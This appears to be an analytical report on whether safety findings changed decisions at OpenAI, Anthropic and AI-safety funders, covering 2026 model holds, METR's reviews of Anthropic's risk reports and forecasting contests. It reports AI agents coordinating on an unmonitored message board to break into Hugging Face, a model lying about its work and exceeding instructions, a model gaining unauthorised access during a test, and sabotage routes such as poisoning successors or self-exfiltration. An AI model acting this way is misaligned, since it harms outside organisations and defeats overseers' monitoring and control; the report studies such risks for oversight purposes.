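| OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Internal cyber evaluations and an attack by OpenAI's agents | The framework's Critical threshold | Stronger safeguards and a limited first release |
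| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests of honesty and respect for limits | A safety "bar" with no public figure | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead |
| Anthropic delays a model, November 2026 | Weak misuse classifiers and a summer of incidents | Anthropic's own view of what the model needs | Leaders' satisfaction with progress |

### When a threshold binds

A threshold binds a company when someone has decided, before the results come in, which finding will trigger it and what the company must then do. The August slowdown comes closest to this. OpenAI had already defined the Critical level and the need for stronger safeguards, so once the model reached that level, its leaders could not openly skip the safeguards without breaking their own policy. When leaders rely on judgement instead, they consider the finding, the schedule and the competition, and they can decide differently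 about the same finding next time.

Even a clear threshold leaves a lot to judgement. Someone at OpenAI had to decide whether the tests showed Critical capability, and later whether the safeguards were strong enough. In August the company acted cautiously before it was sure, but other leaders could have waited for firmer evidence under the same framework. The threshold required safeguards, not a permanent halt, and OpenAI released the model in less than a month.

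A company can also rewrite the threshold, as Anthropic did when it removed its pledge. California's SB 53 limits this only slightly, since developers must follow their published frameworks but can change them if they explain why. The law may even discourage firm promises, because developers can now be fined for breaking their commitments, and a definite commitment to pause is easier to break than a vague one. Anthropic removed its pledge the month after the law took effect, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection, especially since the fine is small for a company of its size.

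One advantage of judgement is that it can deal with problems nobody anticipated. OpenAI had no threshold for flattery in 2025. The dangerous capabilities it assessed for GPT-6.2 were in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and none of these categories covers a model that lies about its work. A developer that held models back only when a capability threshold required it could have released GPT-6.1. It is sensible to treat thresholds as a minimum, so that leaders can be stricter but not more lenient.

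The 2026 holds show that leaders are sometimes stricter. GPT-4o shows how judgement can fail when the people deciding have to weigh a vague warning against good numbers from users. OpenAI's new rules allowed a vague warning to block a launch, but they did not specify how strong the warning had to be, so a future decision-maker could follow them and still launch.

### Other explanations for the holds

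OpenAI and Anthropic both say they held back models because of problems with the models themselves. A company might also hold back a model because of a public incident, legal risk, its commercial position or a political aim.

OpenAI released three other models in the same month, which provides a useful comparison for GPT-6.1. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and Gangwar notes that GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed in the week before the cancellation. Most of the outside pressures on OpenAI applied to all four models. Even Newsom's order of 18 September, which called for stricter AI rules in California, came before the release of Sol and Luna. These pressures therefore don't easily explain why OpenAI stopped only GPT-6.1, whereas bad test results do. The comparison is imperfect because a company may worry less about its lighter models, but it is the best evidence that the finding had an instrumental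 effect.

Incidents better explain the events of August. Agents from OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after working together for months through a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. On 18 August OpenAI announced new security procedures and said it had paused training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) linked the changes to the attack, while Axios linked OpenAI's new safety practices to the discovery that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Both probably contributed, since test evidence that a model might break into well-protected systems is more convincing when the company's agents have just broken into one.

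The attack may also have affected how OpenAI read the tests of GPT-6.1 a month later. A serious incident makes people less sure that their AI systems are safe, so the next worrying finding can change their minds more, as in DellaVigna and colleagues' model of the city trials. GPT-6.1's tendency to exceed its instructions would have looked especially serious after the Hugging Face attack. If so, the incident and the finding are not really competing explanations, and the same test results might have had less effect in the spring.

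Legal exposure is hard to separate from the findings for a similar reason. In August the European Union gained powers to inspect models due for release there, restrict access to its market and fine developers, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress. Lieu was promoting a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. The EU powers applied, and the bill would apply, to models that OpenAI released as well as to the one it held back. However, if a company launches a model after its own tests have found it deceptive, a regulator or court could use that as evidence against the company, so the finding itself creates a legal risk that gives the company another reason to act on it.

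Commercial position is the most serious rival explanation for the GPT-6.1 hold. When OpenAI cancelled the launch, its previous flagship was less than four weeks old, and the company had said that this model surpassed Anthropic's best, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A delay therefore did OpenAI much less commercial harm than if it had been behind. Anthropic was in a similar position in November, having introduced Mythos 5.2 earlier that month. But both companies now release models so often that almost any hold will come soon after a launch, so the timing is weak evidence for the commercial explanation. OpenAI also gave up a planned October release of GPT-6.1, which was supposed to be a major improvement, while competing closely with Anthropic.

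Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could be a reason to release a model or to delay it. A new model brings in revenue and impresses investors, but another attack by a company's own agents just before the sale could be very damaging. Without internal documents, it is impossible to know which consideration mattered more. The low cost of delay probably made it easier for OpenAI to act on the finding, and the public evidence cannot show what it would have done if the delay had been expensive.

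A political motive is much more plausible for Anthropic than for OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed its hold only after a newspaper had reported it, which suggests that it was not seeking credit. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay that also asked for new laws. The essay appeared less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters had reacted against AI, and the Democratic leader in the House had said that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wants to show by example that responsible practices are possible, and to use "market-like forces" to spread them.

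A delay can serve a political purpose and still be a response to a real fault. Anthropic gave specific reasons, and limiting its own employees' use of the model would be a lot to give up for publicity alone. Still, the case for instrumental use is weaker here than for GPT-6.1, because it depends mostly on Amodei's account. It would be much stronger with results, dated before the company chose to delay, showing that the classifiers had failed, or with a January decision that visibly depended on new results.

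### What critics want instead

Twelve days before Amodei's essay, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the removal of the unilateral pause commitment. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

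Anthropic's essay partly addresses the charge about self-improving AI. The company said it would experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later models, and it was already limiting one model's internal use. It had also brought in outside evaluators. The statement may have influenced the essay, but Amodei wrote that the company had "recently" paused releases, so it could have decided to pause before the statement. Two weeks is a short wait, and a six-week delay does not show what Anthropic would do if safety required it to stop for a year while others continued. The old pledge covered that situation, and Amodei's refusal to let competitors pass suggests that the company would not stop.

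Most of OpenAI's critics approved of the decision, so they were gentler. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist in London, told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. Baronchelli also pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health at Sheffield, was more sceptical and thought that the more companies talked about slowing down, the less changed. Newman-Griffis wanted governments, instead of companies, to lead on enforceable rules.

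Amodei similarly proposes in his essay that the government slow AI, either by limiting the computing power available for AI research or by banning the training and release of new models until their developers have suitable safeguards. He prefers a ban because it rewards companies for developing safer technology. A new law could let a federal AI standards centre decide when a pause was necessary. A pause that applied to everyone would remove the competitive argument for dropping the 2023 pledge, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could delete the requirement from its own framework. Congress has not passed such a law, so Anthropic's leaders will decide in January whether their own safeguards are good enough.

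## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Since 2025, it has let outsiders check some of this reasoning, and METR, the non-profit evaluator, has reviewed several of the reports. METR mostly studies Anthropic's argument and asks for the evidence behind it, rather than running tests, and then publishes an opinion on both.

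### What a risk report claims

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first of these risk reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for requirements that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose. The framework now calls for a risk report every three to six months, but it requires outside review only in certain circumstances.

The pilot covered sabotage, in which a model acts on its own, against its developers' wishes, and helps to bring about a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code for later models to exploit, poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks, and too unlikely to have stable harmful goals, for any of these to be a serious danger.

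The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and also covers automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes three main claims about misalignment: Anthropic's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if the models did misbehave.

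Roughly speaking, these claims multiply:

risk = P(able) × P(willing, if able) × P(not stopped, if able and willing).

With invented numbers of 2%, 10% and 50%, the risk is 0.1%. If a better model raises only the first number, to 80%, the risk rises fortyfold to 4%. A report can therefore be right that the risk is low even if two of its three claims are weak, but only while the third holds.

For each claim, METR judges whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees. It calls an objection critical only if the problem is serious enough for METR to reject the conclusion. METR can therefore agree that a risk is low while finding Anthropic's argument poor.

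No one asks METR whether Anthropic should release a model, and METR's first two reviews came too late to change the releases. METR published the first five months after Claude Opus 4 went on sale and finished the second weeks after Opus 4.6 came out. The reviews could still affect what Anthropic told the public, how it monitored its models and how it trained the next ones.

### From agreement to doubt

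METR began its first review in August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, a critique by an internal team and responses to a list of assumptions METR wanted confirmed. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to change its written reasoning. Monitors read this reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but a model punished in training for suspicious thoughts may learn to leave them out.

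Anthropic first replied that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the amount might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later explained in a system card how it had dealt with the problem in several models. This is the clearest instrumental use of METR's work, although it changed only a decision about what to write in a report.

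METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into each new model. Still, it found the evidence strong enough to support the conclusion. As Anthropic revised the report, METR's significant objections fell from six to three.

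METR was less satisfied with the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests as artificial, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a staff survey, in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But five had first said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

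In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic planned some changes to the text, but METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

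| METR's review | Subject | Anthropic's conclusion | Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was very low | Good enough, with three significant issues |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Several weak points |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low | Inadequate evidence |
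| October 2026 | Misalignment in models as of July 2026 | Best guess was that the risk was low | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research by models as of July 2026 | Agreed that the risk was low | The models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

The reviews cover different risks, so the table doesn't show a precise trend. But a more capable model needs a stronger safety argument, and Anthropic's arguments do not seem to have improved as fast as its models.

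### The October 2026 verdict

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) contains METR's most critical verdict. Anthropic had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". METR's best guess was that "low" was correct, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

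METR was relying mostly on the first factor in the formula, which is also the one most likely to change. Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable, so each new model weakens METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk was low.

The review was fairly lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, but it let a harsh verdict through without redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions before publishing. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared. A veto can still make reviewers more cautious, but the October text shows little sign of that.

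### What became of METR's advice

Enough time has passed to trace what happened to some of METR's earlier recommendations. The table also includes two requests that METR expressed as objections or as goals for the terms it works under.

| METR's advice | First given | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the public more about how the models' capabilities compare | 2025 | Anthropic added details before publishing |
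| Avoid needless training pressure on models' written reasoning | 2025 | Anthropic proposed steps for future models |
| Test monitors on known examples of bad behaviour | 2025 | The August 2026 report included evaluations of automated monitoring |
| Collect incidents thoroughly and share them with reviewers | 2025 | Anthropic made large searches, but only after its models had broken into real systems |
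| Consider filtering discussions of scheming out of training data | 2025 | METR's next review mentioned neither the idea nor a reply |
| Explain in testable terms what abilities sabotage would require | February 2026 | Anthropic revised its report within a week, and METR dropped the objection |
| Find out how often models suspect a test and how this affects them | February 2026 | Anthropic listed the problem as a limitation in August; by November it had measured the frequency but said little about the effect |
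| Use stricter capability tests instead of a staff survey | February 2026 | By August, models were scoring too well on Anthropic's best task-based tests for the results to be informative |
| Monitor nearly all use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of 10% | February 2026 | Anthropic described its monitoring at length in August, but METR had doubts about it in October |
| Let Anthropic redact reviews but not veto them | March 2026 | Anthropic gave up its veto in October 2026 |

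Anthropic acted fastest when METR wanted changes to the text of a report. This fits the pattern in the US cities, since Anthropic's staff were already revising the document and could easily add a paragraph. New tests and wider monitoring took longer or left METR unsatisfied. Some of this delay probably came from difficulty more than reluctance, because nobody has a reliable way to measure how a model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

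METR's advice on incidents turned out to be especially important. In 2025, METR pointed out that a claim to have found no concerning incidents would be more convincing if Anthropic put more effort into looking for them. In early 2026, METR was itself reassured that Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks without a major incident. But an early version of the same model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computer systems in January, and nobody at Anthropic noticed until August.

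Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the January incident was discovered. The model was taking a cybersecurity test that was supposed to have no internet access but did because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests and reported three incidents in July. That search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

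The incident does not contradict METR's statement, because it happened before release, in a test without the usual safeguards. It does show how little reassurance an absence of known incidents can give. METR's 2025 advice doesn't deserve credit for the searches, since the break-ins are enough to explain them. But having to show its records to an outsider led Anthropic to find something its own investigation had missed. The William T. Grant Foundation would call this "process use".

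Other changes came too early for the October review to have caused them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described changes Anthropic had made since the July incidents. Anthropic promised deeper access for evaluators in September. In November, it delayed a model partly because it wanted stronger monitoring. METR had also found the monitoring lacking, but the summer's incidents had given Anthropic the same reason for the delay.

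### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", an arrangement called embedded assessment. He said Anthropic would do so immediately. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says the evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

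Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require some redactions. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

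Embedded assessment addresses the main weakness of the earlier reviews, which was that METR mostly had to ask Anthropic for evidence and trust the answers. An evaluator with an employee's access can look for records that nobody thought to send and hear from staff who disagree with the official account. The evaluator can also stay long enough to follow up a suspicion, whereas the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

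In November, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using extensive non-public data that Anthropic shared. With this evidence, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which is a more consequential finding than a complaint about the wording of an argument.

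But the public saw little of the evidence for the wider study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

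METR saw much more in November than in October, when its access was limited and Anthropic redacted nothing, but it could publish a smaller share of what mattered. This is partly unavoidable, since evaluators with more access will see more secrets. Embedded assessment can therefore make METR better informed while leaving the public more dependent on METR's judgement. Anthropic still decides which models to release, how to respond to findings and whether the evaluators can stay.

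### Published evidence and independence

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish more than their conclusions. Cotra says that companies do not yet make safety claims precise enough to verify cleanly, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore thinks that outsiders should mainly investigate and produce new evidence, and that talk of "auditing" is premature.

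Cotra gives three reasons for publishing as much of this evidence as possible. AI companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Outside scientists need the evidence to contribute to safety standards, and they have less to gain from rapid development than company employees do. Publication also lets people judge whether an evaluator's investigation was careful or friendly, which is hard to tell from a verdict alone.

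The first reason conflicts with Anthropic's explanation for its November redactions. Cotra wants competitors to learn from the evidence, but Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Both can be right, because explaining how to monitor an agent is different from explaining how to train a better one. But a study of how AI speeds up research is almost entirely about the second kind of information, so it is particularly hard to be transparent about. METR's reviews of monitoring should be easier to publish in full.

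Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR described its methods but did not share its prompts or code. Readers still need enough evidence to be able to disagree with the evaluator, and after the November redactions an outsider would struggle to do so.

This matters more because METR depends on the companies it assesses. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free access to models and tokens for its evaluations and research. A company that disliked METR's findings could withhold that access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Working with several developers makes METR less dependent on any one of them, but it still needs frontier developers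 to give it access.

In an essay, SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify many of METR's staff under the legal standard for accountants. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

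The point about authority is the strongest of these. Bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot remove them, so Amodei's comparison describes where METR's staff work more accurately than what they can do. The social ties are a concern, but the October review suggests they don't stop METR from criticising Anthropic. Still, METR has agreed with the company's overall rating in every review so far. It may have been right each time, but readers can't rule out a shared blind spot when the people on both sides know each other and much of the evidence is secret.

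Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. This is sensible, but independence alone does not make a finding useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a related problem in its title. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability is difficult for an embedded team, because another scientist cannot repeat its work without the same access inside the company. Embedding more than one team, each free to disagree in public, would partly substitute for repeatability.

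### Does a duty to be audited create a duty to act?

Anthropic chose to have METR review its risk reports, but outside review is becoming less optional. Illinois's SB 315 will require compliance audits from 2028, which is a clear case of imposed use.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a weaker case. Anthropic and other companies signed it with President Trump in September 2026, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. The accord is voluntary, so it puts political pressure on companies but does not legally bind them. The government's minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, after the deadline for hiring auditors.

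Auditors can also have an easier question to answer than METR does. In a compliance audit, they check whether a company followed its rules, while METR judges whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion about danger. If a safety framework requires a risk report every six months, a company that publishes a poor report on time has complied, and an auditor could truthfully say so. METR's verdict of "far from adequate" would not necessarily mean that the company had broken any rule.

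Illinois mainly requires labs to commission an audit and publish a summary, so even an adverse audit need not lead a lab to change its model.

An audit could still lead to action indirectly. If an Illinois audit found that a developer had broken its framework, California's Attorney General could use the published summary as a starting point for enforcing SB 53, which makes such frameworks binding. The developer would then have a legal reason to correct the breach. This would work only if the framework contained a definite promise and the auditor had enough access to tell whether the developer had kept it.

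METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, but METR's opinion does not settle the matter, because Anthropic applies its own threshold. Anthropic also updated its threshold for automated AI research between the February and August reports. A law would have to specify three things to turn the duty to be audited into a duty to act: whose judgement counts when the developer and the auditor disagree, what the developer must do if the auditor is right, and by when.

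## Research commissioned by funders of AI safety

A charitable funder both buys research and chooses the grants, so it can decide whose judgement counts and what it must do in response to a finding. If it learns that dangerous AI is likely to arrive sooner than it thought, it can move its money without losing customers or waiting for a legislature. Research for funders should therefore influence decisions more easily than most research for companies and governments.

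### The Future Fund puts a price on changing its mind

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about AI. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, wrote that its interest in AI depended on difficult judgements that outsiders had not examined enough. He thought it quite possible that the whole concern was "a misguided sideshow", or that the fund should focus on AI even more. Either conclusion would change how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

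Two of the fund's three main questions were about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Beckstead used "AGI" to mean roughly AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that changed the world as much as that would. The third question was how likely humanity was to lose control of AGI and die out or lose much of its future potential.

| Question | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
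|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no such prize |
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

These thresholds are an example of a decision rule fixed in advance, in which a decision-maker states, before anyone does the research, which result will lead to which action. Take the chance of AGI by 2043. Beckstead started at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. An essay that moved him to 45%, or odds of 9 to 11, would earn $500,000. To move a consistent reasoner that far, its evidence would have to be about 3.3 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2043 as if it doesn't:

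(9/11) / (1/4) ≈ 3.3.

An essay that raised his estimate from 20% to 40% could have won a smaller prize, but the $1.5 million prize required raising it above 75%. To do that, the essay would have had to present evidence more than 12 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false.

Because its starting estimates were on record, the fund could not claim afterwards that it had believed the new figure all along. Most other cases of research use are hard to judge because nobody wrote down what the decision-maker thought beforehand. Beckstead wanted large changes because they would have clearer consequences for the fund's work and be easier to recognise.

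But the rule tied a change of belief only to a prize, not to grants. A complete rule might also have committed the fund to doubling its AI budget if the estimate of catastrophe rose to 35% and halving it if the estimate fell to 7%. As with a developer's safety threshold, the people who made the rule also judged whether anything had triggered it. The probabilities were Beckstead's own, the fund had final discretion over every prize, and it did not promise to read each entry or explain its refusals. As a check, it planned a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events over shorter periods. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get $200,000 or more.

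FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, while the contest was still open. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize. The rule was never tested, so nobody knows whether the fund would have paid $1.5 million to an entrant who showed it was wrong.

### Cotra's forecast of when AI would arrive

Open Philanthropy, a larger funder now called Coefficient Giving, had been investigating the same questions with its own staff. Joe Carlsmith recalled in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that the organisation was setting up a team for this when he joined in early 2019. One summary of the hypotheses it examined was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team wanted to set out its reasoning so that a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff could follow it, and then either agree or show where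 it went wrong.

Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra for a report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra (2020) writes in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that the report grew out of discussions with the organisation's technical advisers Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Cotra forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In economic terms, the world economy would have to grow by 20% to 30% a year.

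The method compares the computing power needed to train such a system with the computing power that developers can afford. Nobody knew how much training would require, so Cotra estimated it from several biological "anchors", such as the computation in a human brain or in all animal brains throughout evolution. She assigned a probability to each anchor and, as Epoch AI explains, left 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then projected how quickly growing spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make the required computing power affordable, and arrived at a median date of 2050.

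The forecast has aged unevenly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, finds that Cotra was close on the growth of spending and on the price of computing. She was far too low on algorithms, which made training about 200% more efficient each year instead of the 30% she expected. Altogether, the effective computing power for training grew 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected about 3.6-fold. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. If the gap is a factor of 10¹², the time needed to close it is

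12 / log₁₀(yearly growth),

which is about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's own date was later than this suggests because she expected growth to slow. Her report had warned that she had spent the least time on algorithms of all its main components, and her figure rested mostly on one study of image recognition.

Transformative AI in Cotra's economic sense has not arrived, so events have not strictly refuted the 2050 estimate. But Astral Codex Ten no longer considers a date in the 2050s plausible, and Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Astral Codex Ten defends the stranger anchors, arguing that the highest and lowest cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that using the brains of ancient worms as a guide to AI is a reason to doubt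 the method's other estimates too.

Cotra wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". Holden Karnofsky, the funder's co-founder, explained the report at length on his blog, Cold Takes, but warned that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI in the way the method assumed. In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. Karnofsky adopted the report's framework and taught it to others, which is good evidence of conceptual use. None of these texts mentions a grant that the forecast changed.

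The Future Fund used the report in the same way, taking Cotra's framework without her latest conclusion. Beckstead cited her work on computing requirements when explaining his 20% chance of AGI by 2043, and noted in passing that her updated dates were earlier. Her new median of 2040 implies at least a 50% chance by 2043, and he had offered $500,000 for an argument that would raise his own estimate to 45%. Cotra and Beckstead defined the event a little differently, but not by enough to explain the gap between their estimates.

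### Carlsmith's estimate of the danger

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. According to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report, he divided the path to catastrophe into steps, assigned each a probability and multiplied the probabilities to get roughly 5%.

The product of several probabilities is very sensitive to small changes in each one. If an argument has six steps with a probability of 60% each, the result is about 5%. At 70% each, it is about 12%. Critics say people tend to set each probability a little too low, or forget that a catastrophe could happen by a route that skips a step, and that these errors compound. They call this the "multiple-stage fallacy".

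Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and published twelve of the reviews, with Carlsmith's replies to many of the comments. The reviewers included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to the draft's structure because he thought it more natural to ask about everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive. The organisation later paid 21 superforecasters for reviews, which it published in 2023.

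A year after the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate above 10%. It is unclear how much the reviews influenced this change. In 2025 he still put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits. The forecast runs to 2070, so nobody can judge its accuracy yet.

The reviews had a modest effect on the Future Fund. Beckstead found Carlsmith's probabilities reasonable, though perhaps somewhat low. He wrote that the reviews had helped to varying degrees but would not have won large prizes, meaning that none had moved him very far. Carlsmith names no grant that depended on his report in his account of his years at Open Philanthropy, although he praises the "direct path from research to concrete impact" there.

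### A contest for critics

Ten days after FTX's bankruptcy, Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, invited entries to a smaller competition than the Future Fund's. He later made eligible any work posted after 23 September, the day the Future Fund announced its prizes, so people who had written for the Future Fund's defunct contest could enter the new one. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for six essays on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

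Open Philanthropy planned to give the new contest's prize money to the six best essays. Unlike the Future Fund, it did not require a winner to move anyone's probability estimate past a stated threshold. This made the contest easier to judge and much more likely to pay out, but no one could tell from the prizes whether the funder had changed its mind.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 entries. One first prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect powerful AI within 30 years, and another to an essay arguing that human evolution gives no evidence that AI will suddenly escape its training. Other winners put the chance of "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1% by default, or thought that training AI to imitate people was probably safe.

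Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated threats to humanity. Schukraft called its results the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI. On at least one question, though, the superforecasters' predictions have proved much less accurate than those in Cotra's report. According to a reply in a later debate about Open Philanthropy, they had expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2050 to cost only $300 million. Cotra had predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025.

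Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every winning argument and that another panel could reasonably have chosen differently. Neither his announcement nor the grant record, Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), mentions a belief or a grant that the essays changed. Open Philanthropy had recommended grants of $6.3 million for the institute's future research in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended. The tournament may have encouraged these grants, but they funded more forecasting research and don't show how the tournament's results affected the rest of the AI programme.

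### Did the reports steer grants?

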